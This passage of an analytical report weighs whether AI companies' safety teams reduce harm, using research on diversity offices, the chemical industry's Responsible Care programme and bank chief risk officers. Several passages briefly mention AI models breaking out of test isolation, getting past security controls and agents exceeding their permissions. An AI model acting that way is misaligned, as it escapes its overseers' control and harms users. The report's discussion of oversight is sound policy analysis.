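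xAI makes a poor control group for judging safety teams because Musk's dislike of restrictions could explain both the small team and the permissive product, so the first may not have caused the second. xAI also offered sexual content as a feature, and Grok could publish its pictures straight to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has no such network, so it would have faced less of this danger even without safety staff. If Musk had hired 30 more reviewers but kept the final decision for himself, Grok might have behaved much the same. Meta's lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist, for example, approved romantic chatbot conversations with children.

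## Corporate diversity offices

Elon Musk's claim that safety is everyone's job, and that safety departments have no power, is hard to test on a handful of AI companies. Sociologists have tested a similar idea by comparing what hundreds of American workplaces did to bring more women and minorities into management. Some employers appointed a diversity manager or committee, some relied on training, and some did nothing. Those that acted did so in different years. Larger private employers had to report their staff numbers to the federal government every year, by sex, race and ethnic group, in nine broad job categories. Researchers can therefore see who held management jobs before and after an employer created an office, without relying on the employer's own account of its success.

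### Comparing a workplace with itself

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly combined these government reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a telephone survey of the same workplaces. They asked personnel managers when the workplace had introduced each of seven programmes and whether it had dropped any.

Three of the programmes made particular people responsible for diversity. An employer could hire full-time diversity staff, set up a committee drawn from several departments, or write an affirmative action plan, which sets yearly goals and usually has an officer in charge. Two more aimed at managers' prejudices, through training or through evaluations that rated managers on diversity. The remaining two, networking groups and mentoring, were meant to give women and minorities the contacts that white men already had.

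Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, because simply comparing employers with and without a diversity office would mislead. An employer in a city with many black professionals, for example, might have both an office and more black managers without one causing the other. They subtracted each workplace's long-run average from its yearly figures, which removed the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as industry or location. They also allowed for national trends and for changes in the workplace's size, its other employees, the local labour force and its legal troubles.

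The table gives the average change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group over the years a programme was in place. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. The model estimates a number, b, for each programme and group, and having the programme multiplies the odds by e^b. For white women and diversity committees, b was 0.175, and e^0.175 is about 1.19, so the odds rose by 19%. A dash marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

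| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% | −8% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% | −8% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% | – |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – | – |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% | – |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% | −8% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – | – |

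In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women held 23.0% of management jobs beforehand and an estimated 26.2% with the committee in place, or about three more women among every 100 managers. The percentage increase was larger for black women but represents far fewer people, because their share rose only from 1.4% to 1.8%, or four more among every 1,000 managers.

A new chief executive who cared about diversity might create an office and start promoting women in the same year, and the office's estimated effect would then include some of the chief executive's. To look for signs of such causes, Kalev and colleagues added markers to the model for two and three years before each programme began, and the results barely changed. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point, with similar results, but neither check would detect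 a change that began at the same time as the office.

The survey relied on personnel managers to know when programmes had started, sometimes decades earlier, although the main findings held when the researchers dropped the years before 1990. It also left out workplaces that had closed. The government's category of "management" runs from the lowest managers to the chief executive, so these figures don't show whether women reached the top. Employers could have improved their figures by relabelling ordinary jobs as management, but few workplaces showed the sudden jumps that relabelling would produce, and excluding the few that did made no difference to the results.

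### Putting someone in charge

Kalev and colleagues expected that a goal would lose out to production quotas and financial targets if everyone was responsible for it but it was nobody's main responsibility. Their results fit that expectation. Programmes that put someone in charge had the broadest benefits, while diversity training had almost none. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had training, but only 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff.

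Other programmes also worked better where someone was responsible for diversity. The estimates imply that mentoring raised black women's odds of being managers by about 35% in those workplaces, but it made no clear difference elsewhere. Training and evaluations also did more for white women where someone was responsible. Networking groups were still associated with lower odds for black men, but the drop was about 5% rather than 16%. Combining programmes was less useful, and for black men even three or more together made no clear difference.

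Employers with federal contracts had a similar advantage. Their contracts subjected them to government inspection, and the Labor Department told them to put an official in charge who had authority, resources and access to top management. At these employers, the odds rose by about 11% for white women and 9% for black men after diversity training. At other workplaces, they fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women.

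The survey recorded whether a workplace had a diversity manager, but not how much authority that person had or whom they answered to. It therefore cannot show whether either mattered, and the average may hide large differences between offices. If half the offices raised the odds for a group by 22% and the other half had no effect, the average would still be about 11%.

These findings count against Musk's view that a goal does best without its own department. But they don't show that only specialists can do the work, because committee members generally had other jobs, and committees had larger estimated effects for women than full-time staff did. Both committees and specialists made particular people accountable for progress.

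### Rules that backfired

Imposing rules on managers without monitoring how they applied them could make matters worse. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) extended the analysis to 816 workplaces and added Hispanic and Asian employees. It examined three common reforms meant to stop managers from acting on prejudice: tests for management applicants, written performance ratings, and procedures for employees to complain about discrimination.

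Tests, complaint procedures and performance ratings were each followed by a fall in the share of some disadvantaged groups in management, and none was followed by a clear gain for any disadvantaged group. Tests were followed by losses for every group studied except white men and Asian men. Complaint procedures were followed by losses for every disadvantaged group except Hispanic men, and performance ratings by losses for white women.

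Dobbin and colleagues think managers resisted because the rules limited their freedom to choose. They cite a meatpacking company where white managers in the 1950s told black workers they had failed a test without marking it, then promoted white workers who had not taken it. The company appeared to have an objective procedure, but its managers could ignore it. The survey data do not show what managers were thinking, so the researchers inferred resistance from the pattern of results. Some employers may also have introduced complaint procedures because relations at work were already getting worse. In the three years before each reform, the researchers found earlier changes for several combinations of reform and group, though the overall pattern held.

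Monitoring, whether by a diversity manager or under a federal contract, removed much of the damage. In workplaces with neither, tests reduced the management shares of all seven disadvantaged groups by 10% to 17%. These losses disappeared in workplaces with a federal contract, and in those with a diversity manager they disappeared for every group except black men and black women. The results of performance ratings improved more, since in workplaces with a diversity manager the ratings were followed by gains for black men, black women and Hispanic women. Even with a diversity manager, complaint procedures had mixed results, with black men gaining ground and white women, Hispanic women and Asian men losing it.

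The internal and external monitors seemed to work independently, and having both did not make either more effective. The prospect of a government review apparently did more to make these reforms work than the review itself. Being a government contractor improved the reforms' results, but going through a review did not improve them further. Reviews and discrimination lawsuits still had effects of their own. In the earlier study, the odds rose about 8% for both white women and black men after a government review, and about 15% for white women after a lawsuit.

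Reforms that asked managers to help, instead of restricting them, worked without a monitor. Special efforts to recruit women, such as visits to women's colleges, raised white women's share of management jobs from 22.0% to 24.3% in the average workplace. The effect did not depend on the workplace having a diversity manager or a federal contract. Dobbin and colleagues suggest that people who help look for candidates come to believe in the effort.

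### How diversity managers influence other managers

In *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, Dobbin and Kalev added interviews with managers at 89 firms because statistics on who became a manager couldn't explain what diversity managers did. Diversity managers mostly described following up on other people's decisions. One at an electronics firm near Boston said she kept asking managers "why this person, why not that person?" A manager at a food company whose hiring was scrutinized this way said it "keeps you honest".

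The interviews also suggest why good intentions at headquarters were not enough. At a company the researchers call Global Electronics, one person estimated that executives at headquarters spent 10–15% of their time on diversity, while managers in the units designing and building products spent less than 3%. Those managers tended to hire the first suitable person because they were under pressure to get products out. A local diversity manager gave them a reason to look further. The interviewees' accounts fit the statistics, though people interviewed about a diversity programme may exaggerate its influence.

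Task forces, or committees, also had the advantage that their members came from different departments and could take proposals back to the people who would have to carry them out. Over about seven years, task forces were followed by gains for all seven disadvantaged groups, and diversity managers by clear gains for five.

*Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2024), the latest analysis, extends the data to 2015 and separates two kinds of training. After sessions that taught managers the law and how to avoid lawsuits, white women's share of management fell by 12% and black women's by 14%. After sessions about working with different kinds of people, without the legal warnings, black, Hispanic and Asian men made gains. Even the legal training could add to the effect of a task force or diversity manager, so its results depended on what else the employer did.

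Kalev and Dobbin also cite a survey of 80 workplace safety training programmes, which is closer to the concerns of AI companies. Only 25 changed how people behaved, and only 17 reduced injuries. In Bromley and Powell's terms, most of the policies did not change practice, and some that did still failed to achieve their purpose.

### Symbolic offices with real effects

Another group of scholars, led by Lauren Edelman, sees corporate diversity work as mostly symbolic. In their account, employers adopt diversity programmes to protect themselves from legal liability without changing who works for them. Employers also stretched "diversity" to cover so many differences between people that it lost its connection with civil rights. Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* compares this account with that of Kalev and Dobbin, who see employers as sincere but uninformed.

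The popularity of training fits either explanation. Employers might choose it because it is easy to show to a judge, or because they do not know the research and expect it to work. Kalev and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that employers might want protection from lawsuits more than they wanted diverse managers, and courts often accepted the programmes as evidence of good faith. Experiments and studies of court decisions suggest that diversity structures can reassure people whether or not the structures work.

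The statistics show that a diversity office created for symbolic reasons, where that was the motive, was not always ineffective. In their 2006 study, Kalev and colleagues also compared the earliest adopters of diversity programmes with later ones and found no difference in how well the programmes worked. If the programmes' success depended on sincerity, the earliest adopters should have had better results, since they were presumably the most committed.

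Edelman's reading still explains much that the averages leave out. The most popular programmes were often among the least effective, and some offices in the sample may have done nothing. Plitmann also objects that employers may sincerely comply with a legal idea of diversity that was weak to begin with. She traces this idea to a 1978 Supreme Court case about university admissions, in which Justice Lewis Powell accepted diversity, but not making up for past discrimination, as a reason to consider race. On this view, a diversity office can do its job properly and leave racial inequality largely intact. An AI safety team could have the same problem if it faithfully applied a safety framework whose standards were too low.

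### How far the evidence applies to AI

The case for putting someone in charge probably applies to AI safety most strongly for small, frequent decisions. Diversity managers can seldom stop a product or even an appointment, yet companies saw measurable change after hiring them. AI companies also make many routine choices, such as which data to train on and what an agent may access. Even without power over launches, a safety specialist who regularly asked engineers how they knew a test was isolated might have helped to prevent the Hugging Face attack or the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

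Release decisions are less like hiring. A manager loses little by promoting a different qualified candidate, but a company can lose months of revenue and its lead over rivals by delaying a model, so a safety team will meet much stronger resistance. Diversity managers also questioned managers who had to justify themselves to someone more senior, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, who makes the release decision, answers only to the board.

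Measuring the result is a bigger problem. Employers fill management jobs all the time, and the 2006 study had 16,265 yearly observations of workplaces. Catastrophic AI accidents are, as far as anyone knows, very rare. Suppose five companies each had a 2% chance of one every year, and good safety teams would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without an accident would be about 61% if the teams worked and 36% if they were useless. The first figure is only about 1.7 times the second, so ten accident-free years would be weak evidence that the teams had helped.

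Researchers could count lesser events instead, such as models getting past security controls or testers finding dangerous faults before release. But a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents even if its models behave no worse. Diversity researchers did not have this problem, because counting managers more carefully does not change how many of them are women. They also had reports that every large private employer was legally required to file using the same categories. To compare safety teams in a similar way, researchers would need AI companies to report incidents under common definitions and to disclose how hard they had looked for them.

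## Environmental and sustainability programmes

Since 1987, American chemical plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency each year how much of each chemical they released. Researchers have used these reports to test Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in which chemical companies promise to pollute less and prevent accidents.

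In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster damaged them all. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. The association hoped that better conduct would improve the industry's reputation.

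### Membership without penalties

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) was the first large test of the programme. Members had agreed to more than 100 management practices, but nobody outside a company had to check its compliance. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

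The rules also specified activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990, and 160 by 1996, which left many others for comparison. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. To avoid rating plants as dirty just because they were large, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

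Firms that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to be members, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly than other firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, as the diversity researchers did, the difference could easily have been due to chance. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, and King and Lenox said there was only weak evidence that membership made firms worse.

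They also compared the years before and after the programme began. By one estimate, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report large reductions that Responsible Care had not caused.

King and Lenox think some poor performers joined for cover. If every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership to argue that it was not negligent, much as Meyer and Rowan's firms could point to their No Smoking signs. Dirty firms may instead have joined because they had the most to learn, but then they should have improved faster than non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions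 more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The American nuclear industry had a stricter arrangement. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its own members, but the government regulator can act on the institute's findings. The institute had twice given the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties.

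### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members can confuse the effect of membership with existing differences between the companies. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two by looking at a firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure should not directly change emissions from Dow's plant in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from membership.

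An early version of the study found no clear average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase in pollution relative to the number of employees. The version published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset nearly four years of that decline. The change between versions suggests that the exact figure depends heavily on the data and method, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

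The same researchers reached the opposite result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But the researchers estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, and that membership prevented about 69% of these accidents.

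The researchers made this estimate using a separate federal rule on hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a lot of those pollutants had to cut them anyway, so keeping the programme's pledge to reduce pollution cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. This let the researchers isolate the effect of joining, provided the rule had no separate effect on accidents.

A reduction of 69% is probably too large to take at face value. It implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have been almost four times as accident-prone as other plants, and the result met only a lenient test of statistical significance. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants instead of 2.99. Even the smaller estimate implies a benefit of about $180 million a year in avoided damage.

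The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly at the start, or that other companies caught up.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each costs a company. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers have an obvious interest in preventing one. Closer attention from managers may be enough to make a plant safer, and the programme encouraged that attention by having chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and a company might gain nothing from the expense if the law did not restrict the chemicals involved.

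By the same reasoning, voluntary AI commitments should work best against harms that already cost developers money. A company loses business if its agent deletes a customer's files, so a promise to test for that fault mostly draws managers' attention to something already in the company's interest. A company has less to gain from spending months reducing a small risk that a stranger will misuse its model in a way nobody can trace.

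### What outside auditors changed

Campaigners found early on that members did not reliably keep even simple promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the association had introduced voluntary reviews by other companies, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

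In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The audits began in 2005, and all members had to complete their first by the end of 2007. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002, so membership no longer required much beyond obeying the law. A reply to Lenox's research, printed in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes.

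The audits made no clear difference to pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but the results are disappointing for anyone who expected auditors to fix the programme.

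One likely reason is that the auditors examined companies' procedures. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues explain that the auditors certified management systems, checking whether a company had procedures for setting goals and assessing progress. The certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same limit, so a company can pass either check while its procedures fail to reduce harm.

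Other certification schemes have had better results. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Those plants had chosen certification, whereas the chemical association imposed it on members who might not have wanted it.

### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a promise to self-regulate leads a company to comply better with the law. They studied industrial facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and looked for improvements in both compliance practices and outcomes after a facility made such a promise.

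Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promises under an explicit threat of penalties. These findings are compatible, because a manager who expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to keep a promise, while one who promised in order to escape a penalty has less reason once the danger passes. Regulators presumably threaten companies they already suspect, which could explain part of the difference.

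Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Voluntary commitments therefore seem least reliable at the companies that most need to change. For AI, this would be a reason to trust a new commitment from xAI less than the same commitment from a company that had met its earlier deadlines.

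Andrew King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business essay, that successful programmes depend on impartial checks on compliance, together with pressure from campaigners or the possibility of government regulation. This need not conflict with the finding about threats, because the general possibility of a new law differs from telling one company that it faces a penalty. AI companies that make promises just after a scandal are closer to the company facing a penalty, so what they do in the months after public attention fades will be a better test of them.

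### Chief sustainability officers

Many large companies also have a chief sustainability officer, an executive in charge of their environmental and social conduct. This role is the closest environmental equivalent of an AI company's head of safety. In *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, Fu, Tang and Chen (2020) predicted that these officers would draw other managers' attention to environmental and social issues, and more to harmful conduct than to good works. Their data on S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014 largely supported this prediction.

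Fu and colleagues found stronger effects where the board had its own sustainability committee, and in industries that cause more harm. The committee finding fits the case for letting AI safety staff report to a board committee, although a board that sets one up may already care more about sustainability than most. The results also match the diversity research, in which employers made more progress when they put someone in charge.

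However, the outcome measured was corporate social performance, which covers much more than pollution. A company could improve on this measure by treating its staff or neighbours better while its factories emitted as much as before. The result therefore does not show whether a sustainability officer reduces emissions.

Companies also appoint these officers for reasons that make their effects hard to isolate. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, argue that chief executives watch their rivals' behaviour because they compete with them for public approval. A chief executive who feels threatened when rivals become more responsible may respond by appointing an officer. The same worry could lead the company to buy cleaner equipment or publish a glossier report that year, and a researcher could easily mistake either for the officer's work.

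### How a score can improve while emissions rise

Ratings of corporate responsibility often combine results with policies, staff and disclosure. Suppose a rating gives a company up to 40 points for policies and staff, 30 for disclosure and 30 for low emissions per dollar of sales. In the first year the company has no sustainability officer, discloses little and scores 35. It sells $1 billion of goods and emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 1,000 tonnes per $1 million of sales.

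The next year the company hires an officer, adopts a climate policy and publishes a long report. Its sales rise to $1.5 billion and its emissions to 1.2 million tonnes, or 800 tonnes per $1 million of sales. It now earns more points in all three parts of the rating and might score 75, even though it emits 20% more carbon dioxide than the year before.

An AI company could mislead people in the same way with accurate figures. If its agents exceeded their permissions in one task out of 10,000 and the company halved that rate, its system card would show a clear improvement. But if usage also grew from 100 million to 300 million tasks a year, the number of violations would rise from 10,000 to 15,000. The company should publish both the rate, which shows whether the model has become more reliable, and the total, which shows how much harm people might face.

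Figures that companies must give a regulator are harder to manipulate than a score, though still imperfect. Chemical plants compile their own emissions reports, and inspectors don't monitor every chimney, but the plants must file every year, including years when the numbers look bad. The list of chemicals they must report has changed, so researchers comparing years use only the chemicals that stayed on it throughout. Serious accidents also result in deaths and hospital records that other people can check.

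### How far the chemical record applies to AI

Voluntary AI commitments resemble the early version of Responsible Care. The companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, and the White House accord that six of them signed in September 2026 has no legal force. The chemical industry's record suggests that some companies will sign because they need reputational cover, and that outsiders should infer little from a signature alone. It also suggests that auditors will not help much if they check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

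Nobody could yet repeat the chemical industry studies on AI companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries, almost all firms tend to adopt such a programme at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. AI has the same problem, since twelve companies, including Anthropic, have published safety frameworks. King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries, because few had to publish as much information as the chemical industry did.

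The harms also differ in how regularly they occur. A chemical plant releases something nearly every working day, so its yearly total is good evidence of how well its managers control pollution. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may cause no visible harm for years, then a great deal when one person finds the right questions. Its developer can count refused requests and failed tests, but these counts are only indirect evidence of the danger.

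A legal duty to report would help with the more frequent incidents, provided someone checked the reports. Chemical plants had to report the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's, and King and Lenox used those ratios to estimate the size of plants in earlier years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found the ratios unreliable, writing that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. AI companies asked to count "loss of control" incidents would give far more varied answers unless a regulator defined the term and checked some of them against the underlying logs.

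## Chief risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for monitoring how much a bank as a whole could lose. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that the share of 72 large American banking groups with such an officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, when the banking system was in its worst crisis since the 1930s.

Banks needed a chief risk officer because risk can build up across departments that each look safe. One desk may lend to home buyers while another buys securities backed by mortgages and a third lends to firms that own the same securities. Each can stay within its limit while the bank as a whole bets heavily on house prices. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2008 that senior managers at some firms had missed this kind of exposure. A risk officer's job was to see the bank's total exposure,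 and a safety team has a similar job at an AI company.

Regulators and investors wanted someone in charge of risk. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrain corporate misconduct and excessive risk-taking. Many commercial banks responded by appointing risk officers, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), which summarises a talk by Frank Dobbin, one of the diversity researchers. But 89% of Ellul and Yerramilli's banks already had one by 2002, so the law cannot have caused most of the appointments in that group. The biggest yearly jump came in 2000, soon after banks lost heavily in the Russian financial crisis and Congress let them expand into new businesses. These figures are on the high side because Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit or compliance officers who covered the whole bank. American Banker's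 *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) reported that the position had rarely existed a decade earlier.

### More officers and more derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) concluded that risk officers had encouraged the growth of new, complex and untested derivatives at banks. They wanted to explain why banks' holdings of these contracts soared after so many banks had appointed risk officers. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays. With a credit default swap, for example, a bank pays a regular fee and is compensated if a borrower defaults. The study covered 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto.

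One reason, they argued, was that the officers brought their own idea of the job. Compliance specialists in other fields had gained influence by exaggerating the danger of government penalties. Risk officers instead offered to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit earned for a given amount of risk. Pernell, quoted by the American Sociological Association, says risk officers "rebranded themselves" and came to see a bank's margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money. Derivatives appealed to them as a way to raise risk to the permitted limit.

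Suppose a bank may put $100 million at risk and its loans already account for $80 million. It buys credit default swaps that reduce the figure to $50 million on paper. An officer who wants to minimise risk stops there, but one who wants the most return for the permitted risk approves new loans that put another $50 million at risk, which brings the total to the limit. If the seller of the swaps then goes bankrupt, the bank could lose $130 million, which is more than its limit and more than it had at risk before it bought the swaps.

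Pernell and colleagues also thought that other managers relaxed once their bank had a risk officer. The appointment might have led to "moral licensing", psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. Pernell suggested that everyone else took the new senior post as a sign that someone was already handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves.

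Licensing can leave a bank worse off even if the officer is competent. If traders stop 80% of their own reckless trades, 20% go through. Appointing an officer who stops half of those should reduce the figure to 10%. But if the traders then relax and stop only 50%, the officer still stops half of the rest, and 25% go through. Warren Buffett seems to have had a similar danger in mind when he wrote to his shareholders that "a CEO must not delegate risk control", as quoted by Governance Intelligence.

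The evidence about the officers' agenda is more direct than the evidence for licensing, because officers described their aims to employers and researchers. According to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, some banks' risk staff wanted an influential expert voice in key business decisions, while others wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. Licensing is harder to observe because traders don't record when they check less carefully. An increase in derivatives after an appointment could mean that the traders relaxed or that the officer urged them on.

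### Whether risk-loving banks appointed more officers

Banks that already had more appetite for risk might have been more likely to appoint a chief risk officer, and Ellul and Yerramilli's data suggest this is a serious possibility. They scored each bank on the strength of its risk management. In the stronger half, the face value of derivatives held for trading averaged 184% of the bank's assets, compared with 28% in the weaker half. Much of that gap reflects size, since big banks trade more derivatives and can afford more risk staff. When they compared each bank with itself over time, they found no sign that banks strengthened their risk management after expanding their derivatives trading.

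Pressure from investors could also have produced both the officers and the derivatives. An earlier working paper, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), drew attention to other powerful groups, and its subtitle names chief executives and fund managers. A chief executive whose investors demanded higher returns might have bought derivatives to meet that demand and hired a risk officer to reassure them. As in the diversity studies, comparing a bank with itself over time would not rule this out.

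The Dodd-Frank Act later provided a better test, because banks had to comply regardless of how much risk they wanted to take. It required publicly traded banking groups with at least $50 billion of assets to appoint a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that these requirements had no causal effect on bank risk.

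That result counts against both the idea that appointing a chief risk officer always makes a bank more reckless and the idea that the appointment alone makes it safer. However, the test covers a different period, when regulators were watching banks much more closely than before the crisis, and traders may have had less opportunity to relax.

### The officer's rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six measures of each bank to find out whether risk officers had any influence. Four are about the officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person ranked as an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are about the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average. They combined the six using principal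 component analysis, a statistical method that gave the most weight to the measures that tended to rise and fall together.

They then compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Tail risk was 4.7% across the whole sample from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical amount of variation, its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower. For the average bank, that means a fall of about 4.1% on those days instead of 4.7%. Banks that had scored higher before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

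The relationship was loose, as the scores of individual banks show. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 before the crisis, while Citigroup, which needed a larger government rescue, scored 0.48. But Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67, and came so close to failing in 2008 that it had to sell itself to Wells Fargo.

A bank's cautious culture might lead it both to respect its risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's standing would not be the reason it avoided them. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks that had suffered most in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from changes at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own culture should not have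 influenced. The results held, although they acknowledged that the effects of risk management and culture are very difficult to separate.

The index also combines the officer's power with the quality of the board. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two for the crisis years, the officer's relative pay was mainly associated with higher profits, while board oversight seemed to account for the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. A well-paid officer may therefore need directors who understand risk and meet often enough to act.

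In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with stronger risk management traded fewer derivatives during the crisis, but in the 2012 version this link was no longer statistically significant. So a strong risk officer may not have kept a bank from trading the derivatives that worried Pernell and colleagues.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom chief risk officers reported to. They compared 2006 data on 372 American banks with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. About one bank in eight had a chief risk officer on its executive board, and this made no clear difference to returns.

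Aebi and colleagues could also identify whom the chief risk officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. After allowing for size, capital, past returns and other differences, they estimated that share returns were 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported directly to the board, and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Someone who invested $100 in each kind of bank would have ended the period with about $52 more from the bank whose officer reported to the board. Profits relative to shareholders' capital followed a similar pattern.

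Those estimates rest on very few banks. Only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result substantially. Aebi and colleagues also could not rule out that better-run boards had chosen to hear from the officer directly. They measured how banks performed in a single crisis, which reflects luck as well as risk.

Still, the study suggests that a senior risk officer is not necessarily independent. All six officers who reported to the chief executive also sat on the executive board. But the chief executive was responsible for growth, and Aebi and colleagues think that risk received too little attention under this arrangement.

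Aebi and colleagues found a similar pattern for risk committees. Having one was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each yearly meeting was associated with an increase of about 5 points. On those figures, a committee would have to meet at least seven times a year to be better than none. Banks in trouble may have set up committees in response, but a committee that rarely meets could also give false comfort.

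### The post and the power

Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after banks created the post of chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli and Aebi and colleagues also measured how much influence the officer had. The post often came without much influence. In 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, but only 52% ranked as executives and 34% were among their bank's five highest earners. Appointing risk officers could therefore have made banks riskier on average even if powerful officers made their own banks safer.

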